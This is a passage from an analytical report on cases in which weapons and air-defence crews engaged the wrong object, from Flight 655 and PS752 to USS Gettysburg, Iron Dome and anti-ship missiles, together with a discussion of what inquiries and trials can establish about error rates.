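A fairly convincing explanation for the false IFF reading is that one operator's IFF set picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The set read replies from a chosen distance, and selecting an aircraft's track did not make it follow that aircraft. The operator had set it to the area of the airfield as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the set could have received a reply from the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and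 a colleague put that label on the large screen. The main Aegis computers never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner's track.

The mistaken reports that the airliner was descending are harder to explain. Captain Will Rogers received correct heights until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began to report repeatedly that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height in real time. The officer advising him on air defence had a console that could, but he passed on the spoken reports without checking it.

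Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had misread his console, or had called out only the falling distance, which others mistook for height. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed that stress had led the petty officer to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The two reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed, and their theory would be difficult to test. One operator also misremembered when the airliner was at 7,800 feet. It was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreckage fell.

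The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. Aegis first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides had given the same aircraft. In that account, the computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers then asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

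Fogarty had ruled out a confusion of tracks because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that leaves open a confusion over 4474. His timeline records that a British warship used that number for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and that somebody on Vincennes selected the track for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. The aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the airliner. The similar speeds support the historians' account but don't prove it, since many jets fly at about that speed. If the historians are right, this was an input error much like a swap of two tracks, except that people kept using a number after the computer had reassigned it.

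### Whether correct readings would have saved the airliner

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether correct readings would have changed the outcome. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

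Crowe meant this to defend the captain, but it amounts to a serious criticism of the rules. If he was right, an airliner could match the description of an attacker even when every reading was correct. American ships were under standing guidance to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required positive identification before an attack, except for aircraft that showed hostile intent. Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, had left an airfield that military aircraft also used, was flying towards the ship, gave off no radar signals that the ship could identify, and did not answer the radio, all of which could happen on a routine flight.

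On Crowe's reading, the main fault was a badly specified target profile that people applied themselves. Aegis also had an automatic rule for labelling tracks as enemies, but it covered only objects flying far higher and faster than any airliner. Crist ordered that the guidance on tracks from Iran be corrected, while Fogarty recommended keeping the rules of engagement unchanged.

Fogarty also noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for use on the open ocean. The Navy was using them in the Gulf, where civil air routes covered at least half of the navigable water and an aircraft could reach a ship within minutes of take-off.

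The airliner's silence was especially weak evidence that it was hostile. Vincennes broadcast warnings on a military distress frequency and a civil one. The task force had briefed arriving ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the civil frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers. Fogarty also thought the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, investigated separately and found that only one challenge was specifically coded for Flight 655, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

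Recent experience may also have misled the crew about what was in the sky. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. The traffic as a whole was very different from the aircraft that ships chose to challenge. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre's area.

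Most of those flights were high up and easy to recognise, so departures from Bandar Abbas make a fairer comparison. The airfield had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, and F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there. Iran also flew F-4 fighters from the airfield, and a gun battle made a military take-off more likely: eleven fighters had scrambled during a clash in the same waters in April. The crew had good reason to consider an attack, but an airliner was also a realistic possibility.

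USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was no threat. Two members of his crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. Naval History and Heritage Command historians write that the captain also took it for an airliner but did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own. The comparison is imperfect, since the airliner was not heading for Sides and Sides was not in the gun battle, but it shows that it was possible to identify the aircraft correctly from the readings available at the time.

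### Flight PS752 and the battery that faced the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's main international airport at 06:12 on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had launched missiles into Iraq. Iran's air defences were on high alert. A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 from a Tor, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles and that NATO calls the SA-15. All 176 people on board died.

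Iran's final report concludes that the air-defence unit mistook the airliner for a threat because its Tor missile system was misaligned, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021). The misalignment was the first in a chain of errors that Iran's report blames. A Tor must be aligned with north to show an object's direction correctly. Iran gave the error as 105 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport, which was south-east of the unit, would have appeared to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

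That would be a large input error, but a misalignment only rotates the whole picture around the battery. Each object's distance, height, speed and rate of approach stay the same, so the operator should still have seen something climbing at an airliner's speed, even if it seemed to come from the wrong direction.

Canada, which had many citizens and residents on board, set up a forensic team to examine Iran's account. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* gives the team's findings, based on public sources, classified documents and outside experts. Its chapter on the alignment, *Operator Action #1*, accepts that an operator could introduce a 105-degree error by failing to follow set-up procedures. It concludes that the error was not enough to explain the launch, because a working Tor should let its operator distinguish a cruise missile from a large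 civil aircraft, and other procedures exist to catch a mistake.

The team also doubted Iran's explanation that the error arose when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54. A Tor can lose its orientation when it travels on a trailer with its power off, but this one would probably have driven itself such a short distance, and a move like that does not normally require realignment.

Iran said that the unit then stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. Four other airliners left the same airport between the move and the departure of PS752. If the radar was on, each of them should also have seemed to come from the south-west, giving the operator or his commanders four chances to notice the error. They would have had almost no chance to notice it with the radar off. The team found it hard to believe that a battery on high alert had sat inactive for more than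 an hour, and thought it had probably been operating throughout.

The Government of Canada's *Command and Control Failures* concludes from this that the unit's commanders very likely missed several opportunities to correct the alignment. The reasoning is plausible but indirect. Iran's procedures required an operator to contact a coordination centre to verify targets, so the team infers that this operator did so for earlier flights, but it had no log or recording of those exchanges. The inference fails if the standby claim is true.

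Iran also said that the operator could not reach the coordination centre and fired without the approval he needed. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded communications system more likely. It noted that an outage should have affected other units too, but Iran had not reported this. According to the Government of Canada report, Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying a civil aircraft as "low" before the shooting. It kept the airspace open, and the only safeguard that would have covered PS752 was a military centre that was supposed to pass information about civil flights to the air defences. Nobody outside Iran can tell whether that information reached the battery.

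If Iran's account is accurate, the shooting involved an input error and the failure of the only check on it. Iran has not said what, if anything, the operator did to test whether the object was an airliner, so it is impossible to tell whether he applied a poor target profile for a cruise missile or ignored a good one.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier and its escorts. American aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and survived. The second missile passed one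 or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of IFF faults. The ship's displays showed out-of-date IFF information, failed to show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, and did not match IFF information with the network through which ships share radar tracks. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. According to Defense-Aerospace's account of the investigation, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

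Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, could have made up for the loss, but it had been unreliable for weeks. On the night of the shooting it went down for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the launch, but investigators still listed a fault in the part that reports each aircraft's own position and identity. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

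Some of the crew's information was wrong for other reasons. Air Force Times reports that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. Not every unit had received the night's air defence plan. Late changes had also sent strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

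A jet approaching a carrier to land descends towards the ships, as an attacking missile may do. Once the crew thought that no friendly aircraft were in the air, they had little reason to think an unknown object on that path was harmless. A working IFF display would have identified both jets, so this was an input error that probably decided the outcome. The published accounts do not specify what speed, height or course the crew or Aegis took as signs of a cruise missile, so it is unclear whether the profile was also too broad.

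The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 began with a transponder fault in that one aircraft. On Gettysburg the fault was in the ship, so it could stop the crew from seeing several aircraft as friendly at once. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. Treating the targeting of the three F/A-18s as independent mistakes would exaggerate how often crews misjudge an aircraft and hide how much harm one shared fault can do.

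The fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board" and that contractors were correcting the software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million on faults in Aegis since the shooting.

Investigators nevertheless faulted the captain, concluding that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The crew had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Navy had relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command in January 2025.

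### Losses in 2026

The United States also lost aircraft to friendly fire in its war with Iran. On 4 December 2026 an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly, and a full investigation was under way (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

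"Incorrect targeting" could describe a wrong label on a radar display, a pilot's misjudgement or a missile that switched to another aircraft, so we can't infer anything about a target profile from the phrase. Slayton also counts three American F-15s, the F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March, among the friendly-fire losses of the war's early weeks. Calling their loss friendly fire does not explain why anyone took them for the enemy.

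### What an inquiry can establish

A good inquiry can reconstruct events, sometimes to the second, but how well it does so depends on what the machines recorded and who holds the recordings. Fogarty's team could trace Flight 655's climb and many of the buttons operators pressed. It could not recover data from the displays that Rogers and his senior advisers used, so it had to rely on their accounts of what they had looked at. Canada's forensic team was much worse off because, as the Government of Canada's *Conclusion* acknowledges, only Iran has full access to the evidence, the crash site and the witnesses.

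Inquiries are also good at finding conditions that contributed to a shooting, but they can rarely measure how much each one mattered. Many of those conditions are present on days when nothing goes wrong. If Gettysburg's identification systems broke down 11 times a day, they must have failed many times without anyone firing on a friendly jet. The same software fault affected other ships, and American ships were meant to label every aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy". None of these conditions was enough by itself to cause a shooting. Investigators would also need records from uneventful days to estimate how much each condition raised the risk, and an inquiry into a single disaster seldom collects them.

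An error rate is even harder to establish, because it requires a count of all the occasions on which the same mistake could have happened. Even with that count, a single event gives only a very rough estimate. Suppose a ship shot down one friendly aircraft in 100,000 friendly flights. If the flights were independent and carried equal risk, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000, a roughly 220-fold range. The calculation also assumes that the ship was chosen before anyone knew whether it would shoot down a friendly aircraft. Inquiries open because a shooting has happened, so a rate calculated from the ships they examine will be too high for ships in general.

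Inquiries also assign blame, and the bodies that run them usually have something at stake. In 1988 the Pentagon's first statements described an aircraft behaving like an attacking fighter. Crowe said it was flying at more than 500 mph, diving, and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The correction is more credible because it came from inside the Navy and embarrassed the Navy's superiors.

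The report's conclusions about responsibility deserve more caution. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* says that senior Navy officers feared the shooting would discredit Aegis, and that leaks then blamed its operators. Fogarty praised the system's performance but found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, partly because, in his view, it had started the gun battle. Fogarty's findings record that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during that battle, which Crowe's review of the events omits.

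Iran's report on PS752 assigned blame in nearly the opposite way. It described the operator's errors in some detail but included almost nothing about the commanders who had placed him there, supervised him and kept the airspace open. Canada criticized this omission. It wanted Iran to answer for the deaths and so had a reason to look for fault among more senior officials, but its criticism on this point holds because anyone can confirm the omission by reading the report.

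The Navy was partly open about Gettysburg. Its summary, reproduced by SeaWaves, lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion in the carrier group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only the summary would blame people. But officers openly discussed the faulty equipment with reporters on the day of the release, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's overall risk. The Navy withheld the names of those it held responsible and any punishments.

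The two American inquiries judged their captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information that reached him, much of which was wrong, and called his decision prudent. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision to fire by the "totality of information available" to the captain. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, because the consoles around him showed an airliner climbing.

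## Records of weapons that engaged the wrong object

Few wrong engagements lead to a public inquiry as thorough as Fogarty's. The evidence for most others is a press briefing, a spokesman's statement or a historian's reconstruction. These shorter records omit more detail, but some describe weapons whose own sensors picked the wrong object, with less human judgement involved than on Vincennes or Gettysburg.

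### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel fired interceptors at machine-gun bullets. Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was holding a large live-fire exercise there, and the system classified some of the gunfire as rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports ten interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20. At roughly $50,000 per interceptor, the total cost was about $500,000 by the first count and $1 million by the second.

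The next day Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters there had been "neither a human nor technical error". He attributed the launch to "over-sensitivity". The air force had made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned in Gaza for the coming weeks, and the crew had five seconds to decide.

A bullet fired into the air follows the same kind of arc as a rocket whose motor has burned out. In *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, Zitun quotes Haimovich as saying that the fire "acted ballistically for all intents and purposes". Bullets are much smaller than rockets, but the press accounts don't explain what normally excludes them or what the more sensitive setting relaxed.

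Both of Haimovich's denials can be true even if the setting was wrong. The radar may have measured the bullets correctly, the computer may have applied its setting correctly, and the battery commander may have followed orders. In that case the system worked as set, but it was well specified only if its settings matched what people wanted it to hit. Iron Dome exists to stop rockets and shells that would land in a defended area. If its profile also included machine-gun bullets, it had a specification error, even though somebody had chosen the setting deliberately.

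Haimovich said that the air force treats anything launched from the ground towards Israel as a threat, and that at the time he did not care whether it was a mortar, a rocket or a heavy machine gun. By that definition, the bullets were intended targets and there was no false positive. The definition is awkward, though, because it would commit the air force to spending a $50,000 interceptor on a bullet. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "over-sensitivity", which implies that the sensitivity was set too high.

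Haimovich had a better defence, that a cautious setting will cause some false launches. He told reporters that the air force "tries to find a balance" between sensitivity and false alarms, and that in quiet times he would intercept things he would let through in an emergency. This is consistent with signal detection theory, which favours a more sensitive setting when a miss could kill a family and a false alarm mostly costs money. By that reasoning, an occasional salvo at nothing would not be a mistake.

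The defence holds only if the air force had considered all the consequences of a mistaken launch. The launches set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross points out that false alarms can make people take later sirens less seriously. Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions in response. Gross suggests that the army may have mistakenly believed the exercise fire was aimed at Israel.

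The tension that led the air force to raise the sensitivity also brought more gunfire, which was a reason to raise the threshold even though the greater risk of rockets was a reason to lower it. Whether the threshold should have gone up or down depends on how much the gunfire and the rocket risk had each increased, and the air force published no figures for either.

Gunfire had already caused a false launch more than two years earlier. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reports that shooting inside Gaza set off a siren and that a battery at Ashkelon fired one interceptor, which exploded in mid-air once it was clear there was nothing to hit. The article attributes the launch to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive, but names no source. If the report is right, the air force knew by 2018 that gunfire could match the profile, so commanders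 had either accepted such launches or failed to find a way to exclude gunfire without also excluding rockets.

### Anti-ship missiles that found another ship

On 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon without an explosive warhead at a hulk. The missile hit the Indian freighter Jag Vivek instead and killed a crew member.

The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quotes the Navy as saying that the aircraft had fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target". *The Nation* (1988), a brief item in the same newspaper, also reports that the guidance system locked on to the freighter. The two articles give the freighter's length as 550 and 250 feet, so they are little help in judging how closely its echo resembled the hulk's.

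Both ships were out of sight when the pilot fired. The Navy gave the missile's speed as 684 mph and its nominal range as 65 miles, a distance it would cover in under six minutes. At 15 knots, an assumed but ordinary speed for a freighter, Jag Vivek would have travelled less than one and a half nautical miles in that time, so it must have been close to the missile's course, or to the hulk, before the launch.

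The freighter's captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said that staff at the missile range had given him a course to steer and told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was clear of the area. The Navy said that he was in restricted waters and that it had announced the exercise four days earlier. If the captain was right, somebody on the range knew about the freighter and misjudged where it would be safe. The Navy had just opened its inquiry when the newspaper reported these claims. In either account, the seeker probably worked as its designers intended, but the exercise plan had not allowed for the freighter's presence on the range.

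The launch and the choice of target were even more clearly separate in a Taiwanese case. On 1 July 2016, a patrol vessel in harbour at Kaohsiung accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, during a drill. It hit a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three others. *Taiwan anti ship missile destroys fishing boat* (Defense News, 2016) cites an unnamed defence ministry source who said that a sailor had switched the system from simulation to combat mode and given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away.

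The missile flew about 75 km, almost exactly 40 nautical miles (DW, *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch*, 2016). This suggests that it went to roughly the invented position and searched there for a ship. Vice Admiral Mei Chia-shu said the missile's targeting system had tracked the boat and hit it directly (CSIS, *Hsiung Feng III*). He blamed operators for not following standard procedure (Taipei Times, *Probe after missile blunder in Strait*, 2016).

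That explains the launch, but the missile hit a fishing boat because of its own target profile. No real vessel was an intended target, so any vessel it found would have been a false positive. The 60-ton trawler it hit was far smaller than the warships that such missiles are mainly built to sink. Taiwan's navy may have wanted the profile to include small attack craft, which would make it hard to exclude a trawler by the size of its echo alone. The published accounts don't establish whether it did.

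The evidence is thinner for Konarak, an Iranian support vessel. On 10 May 2020 the frigate Jamaran hit it with an anti-ship missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 of the crew and injuring 15. Dahlgren (2020), in *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident*, writes that Jamaran had fired at a training target released by Konarak, which had stayed too close. The Oman Observer's *Iranian warship hit by missile in training accident, killing 19 sailors* (2020) attributes the same explanation to Iran's state broadcaster.

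The armed forces said less. Dawn's *19 die as Iran warship hit by ‘friendly fire’ in Gulf waters* reports that they announced an "accident" and asked people to "avoid speculation". The defence publisher Janes noted that the navy's statements gave no details and that the story of the target came from unofficial reports. That story would fit either a seeker that locked onto the ship's echo instead of the target's or a crew that had entered the wrong position, and no published evidence distinguishes between the two.

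### Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet anti-ship missile at a group of British ships built around two aircraft carriers. The missiles hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, which was carrying helicopters and ammunition, and twelve people on board died. In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack from ships' logs, the official Board of Inquiry's report and correspondence with witnesses.

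The pilots reported seeing two large vessels behind a smaller one on their radar and selecting the largest. Brooks concludes that the largest was probably the carrier HMS Hermes. As the missiles approached, the smaller ship, the frigate HMS Ambuscade, fired chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar. A week later the Ministry of Defence told the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that Ambuscade had lured the missiles away and that they had homed in on Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, gave a similar account in his memoirs and thought the pilots had probably aimed at Ambuscade.

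Brooks agrees that the missiles searched for a new target after passing through the chaff. But this reconstruction includes a second possible target, Hermes, which the official versions had left out. Hermes was heading straight at the missiles and trailing its own chaff, while Atlantic Conveyor lay side-on and so probably returned a larger echo.

The ship was side-on because Hermes had ordered it to turn that way, contrary to the agreed plan. Woodward told Brooks that he would never have authorised turning the ship into danger. Brooks asks whether somebody garbled a signal, so that an instruction to turn by 40 degrees became an instruction to steer a course of 040. A turn of 40 degrees would have put the ship on the planned course, but no witness confirms the mistake.

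A container ship and a carrier both appeared to the seekers as large radar echoes, and nothing in the reconstruction suggests that the seekers measured either one wrongly. The scene had changed since the pilots chose their target, because the ships had turned and released chaff. Atlantic Conveyor counts as a false positive if the pilots meant to sink a carrier, but not if they meant to sink any large ship in the British force. The commander of Britain's land forces considered its loss the most serious of the war.

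### Phalanx, chaff and a tow plane

Ships can also fire on chaff launched by their own side. Brooks writes that six missiles from the other carrier, Invincible, exploded near Hermes during the same attack, and that Invincible had probably fired them at Hermes's chaff. Off Kuwait on 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff, and the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which the crew had set to engage automatically, shot at the chaff. About four rounds hit Missouri, and one went through a bulkhead.

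The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a later investigation into depleted uranium, places the burst during an Iraqi missile attack and attributes it to a malfunction that happened "for some reason". The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm. In this account, a British destroyer's crew saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a missile. Missouri then fired its chaff, which fell between the two American ships. If this is right, the chaff that the gun targeted as a missile was in the air because people had mistaken smoke for one.

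A chaff cloud returns a strong echo but drifts at about the speed of the wind, so a gun that engages only fast objects heading for its ship should have ignored it. Either Phalanx measured the cloud's movement wrongly, which would be an input error, or its criteria allowed it to engage slow objects. The word "malfunction" could describe the first possibility, but neither account gives enough detail to rule out the second. The battleship Missouri was damaged because it was in the line of fire, and a target profile doesn't cover what lies behind the target.

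On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was supposed to shoot at a target towed by an American A-6 bomber. The ship's Phalanx shot down the bomber instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. The aircraft and the target were moving at the same speed on the same course, so both would fit the same profile based on movement. Radar-reflecting material in the target would have made it easier to detect but would not have ruled out the aircraft in front of it as a target.

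The distance between the aircraft and the target is in dispute. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, and a Japanese official put it at 100 metres. At the bomber's speed of 340 knots, the target would have trailed the aircraft by more than 20 seconds in the first case and about half a second in the second. A crew could reasonably be expected to tell the two apart with a 20-second gap, but hardly with a gap of half a second.

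The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem. The War Zone writes that the cause turned out to be human error but doesn't describe the error. Someone may have enabled the gun too early, so that it fired at the first object that matched its target definition, or may have aimed it at the bomber, which would hardly be a fault in the weapon's sensing.

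### The house in Sofia

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an anti-radiation missile destroyed a house on the edge of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria. Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* quotes NATO spokesman Jamie Shea, who said a pilot had fired in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to the aircraft, and that the missile strayed after the radar was "turned off".

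Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot near the border. They thought that without a signal to follow, the missile would have flown on to the end of its range.

If that is right, the house never matched the target profile. The intended target over Yugoslavia stopped matching it, and the missile came down wherever its flight ended. In 2003, by contrast, an American missile of the same general kind damaged a Patriot radar because the radar matched its profile. Specification error, distribution shift and input error all concern how a profile sorts objects, whereas the Sofia failure concerns what the missile did once it had no match. Brimstone's designers dealt with that problem by making their missile destroy itself. The missile that hit the house may instead have turned towards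 another transmitter in or near Sofia, but none of the accounts mentions one.

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Intended target | What the weapon hit or fired at | What the two shared to the sensor | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, 2015 | Rockets and shells | Gunfire inside Gaza | Unknown; probably a ballistic arc | Specification error after an upgrade, if the press report is right |
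| Iron Dome, 2018 | Rockets and shells | Machine-gun bullets | A ballistic arc towards Israel | Specification error, or the accepted price of a cautious setting |
| Harpoon, 1988 | A target hulk | The freighter Jag Vivek | A ship's radar echo | Distribution shift: an extra ship on the range; blame disputed |
| Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | None; the target was simulated | A 60-ton trawler | A vessel's radar echo | Accidental launch, then a profile that admitted a small boat |
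| Noor, 2020 | A training target | The support vessel Konarak | Unknown; probably a radar echo | Unknown |
| Exocet, 1982 | Probably the carrier Hermes | The container ship Atlantic Conveyor | A large ship's radar echo | Distribution shift after launch, with a broad profile |
| Phalanx, 1991 | Anti-ship missiles | Chaff, with stray rounds hitting Missouri | A strong radar echo; movement unknown | Unknown; officially a malfunction |
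| Phalanx, 1996 | A towed target | The aircraft towing it | Speed and course | Human error of an unstated kind |
| Anti-radiation missile, 1999 | A Yugoslav radar | A house in Sofia | Probably nothing | Loss of the target's signal |

### Which errors leave a record

The missile that wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia made the international news, but others also landed in Bulgaria. A British minister told the House of Lords that June that six had fallen there since the conflict began, and that NATO had admitted that five were its own, fired in error (Hansard 1999). The minister did not say what kinds of missile they were or what the pilots had aimed at.

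Other errors go unnoticed even by the people they hit. Most of the American crews whose vehicles came under friendly tank fire in the Gulf War at first believed that the rounds were Iraqi, according to the US Department of Defense. Investigators could tell that the rounds were American because American depleted-uranium rounds leave radioactive traces in the holes they make. The official count of Americans killed by friendly fire took months to reach 35, the figure in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. People aimed those guns, but a targeting error by a seeker would be at least as hard to recognise if the warhead left no distinctive trace.

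Four of the nine cases in the table happened in exercises or drills. This is probably more because mistakes in exercises get noticed and reported than because exercises are dangerous. The firing side knows exactly what it meant to hit, and the victims are usually its own people or foreigners who can complain to a newspaper, as Jag Vivek's captain did. In a war, a missile that sinks the wrong enemy ship may be recorded as a success. If a missile meant for a tank hits a lorry behind enemy lines, there may be no witness who knows what the intended target was.

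Governments also withhold information about these incidents. Hansard (1984) records a British minister saying that reports of boards of inquiry were not normally published. The Ministry of Defence's paper to Thatcher about the Exocet attack became public only in 2012, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* catalogue. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* still lists a file of witness statements from the Atlantic Conveyor inquiry as closed. Changes in terminology can also hide cases. Abraham's *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* reports that the Pentagon announced in December 2026 that it was replacing "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". Anyone counting incidents by their official label will therefore have to search for both terms.

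Correct refusals leave even less trace, because journalists have nothing to report when a Phalanx tracks an airliner and holds fire, or Iron Dome ignores a burst of gunfire. The public record therefore can't show which weapon has the better profile. Suppose one weapon makes 100 false matches at sea, 99 on floating debris and one on a yacht, while another makes three in a busy harbour and hits a ferry each time. Newspapers would report one of the first weapon's 100 errors and all three of the second's, so the second would look worse.

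## Trials and experiments on target recognition

Public records of wrong hits omit the harmless objects that a weapon encountered but did not attack. Testers can count these objects because they decide what is on the range. They can therefore measure a false-positive rate directly, but only if they include enough harmless objects in the trial.

### Range trials of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American bomb that scatters forty heat-sensing warheads from ten BLU-108 submunitions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported on its trials in *Munitions Procurement* (1991). By May 1991, 33 of the 38 developmental tests in the Air Force's plan had succeeded, but only 11 of the 30 operational tests had. The Air Force planned to hold three of the developmental tests and ten of the operational tests after a production decision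 due that September. GAO concluded from the results so far that the weapon could damage or destroy several tanks and armoured vehicles as designed.

*Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, an entry in the annual report for 1998 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), cites a 1996 finding that the weapon was effective only when aircraft released it at low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive. The Air Force was by then working on an improved version. DOT&E's 2004 entry of the same title reports that this version had met all its requirements in 2002. In a test in February 2004, the Air Force released a single bomb against the same array of targets, and the average number of kills per target exceeded the requirement.

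Neither DOT&E entry gives the number of targets in the array or mentions civilian vehicles. The improved version was meant partly to perform better against countermeasures, so testers presumably set out some decoys or camouflage, but the entries give no count of those either. The published score was kills per target, so a warhead that fired at a hot barrel or a parked bus would have affected it only by leaving one fewer warhead for the tanks.

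The same upgrade widened the target profile. The Air Force added a laser to the heat sensor, partly to make the weapon work better on cooler vehicles, and changed the warhead to do more damage to targets softer than tanks. DOT&E describes the intended targets as armoured and support vehicles, which would include an army lorry. Civilians drive similar lorries, so it became more important to put some on the test range.

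One public error rate for the weapon covers warheads that fail to explode and remain on the ground, where they endanger whoever finds them. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the bomb met a former Pentagon limit of less than 1 per cent for such failures. The rate does not count warheads that explode over the wrong vehicle.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the testers had set out harmless objects and the weapon had ignored every one. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a rare error may simply not have happened yet. If p is the chance of a false match in each trial and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false match at all is

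(1 − p)^n.

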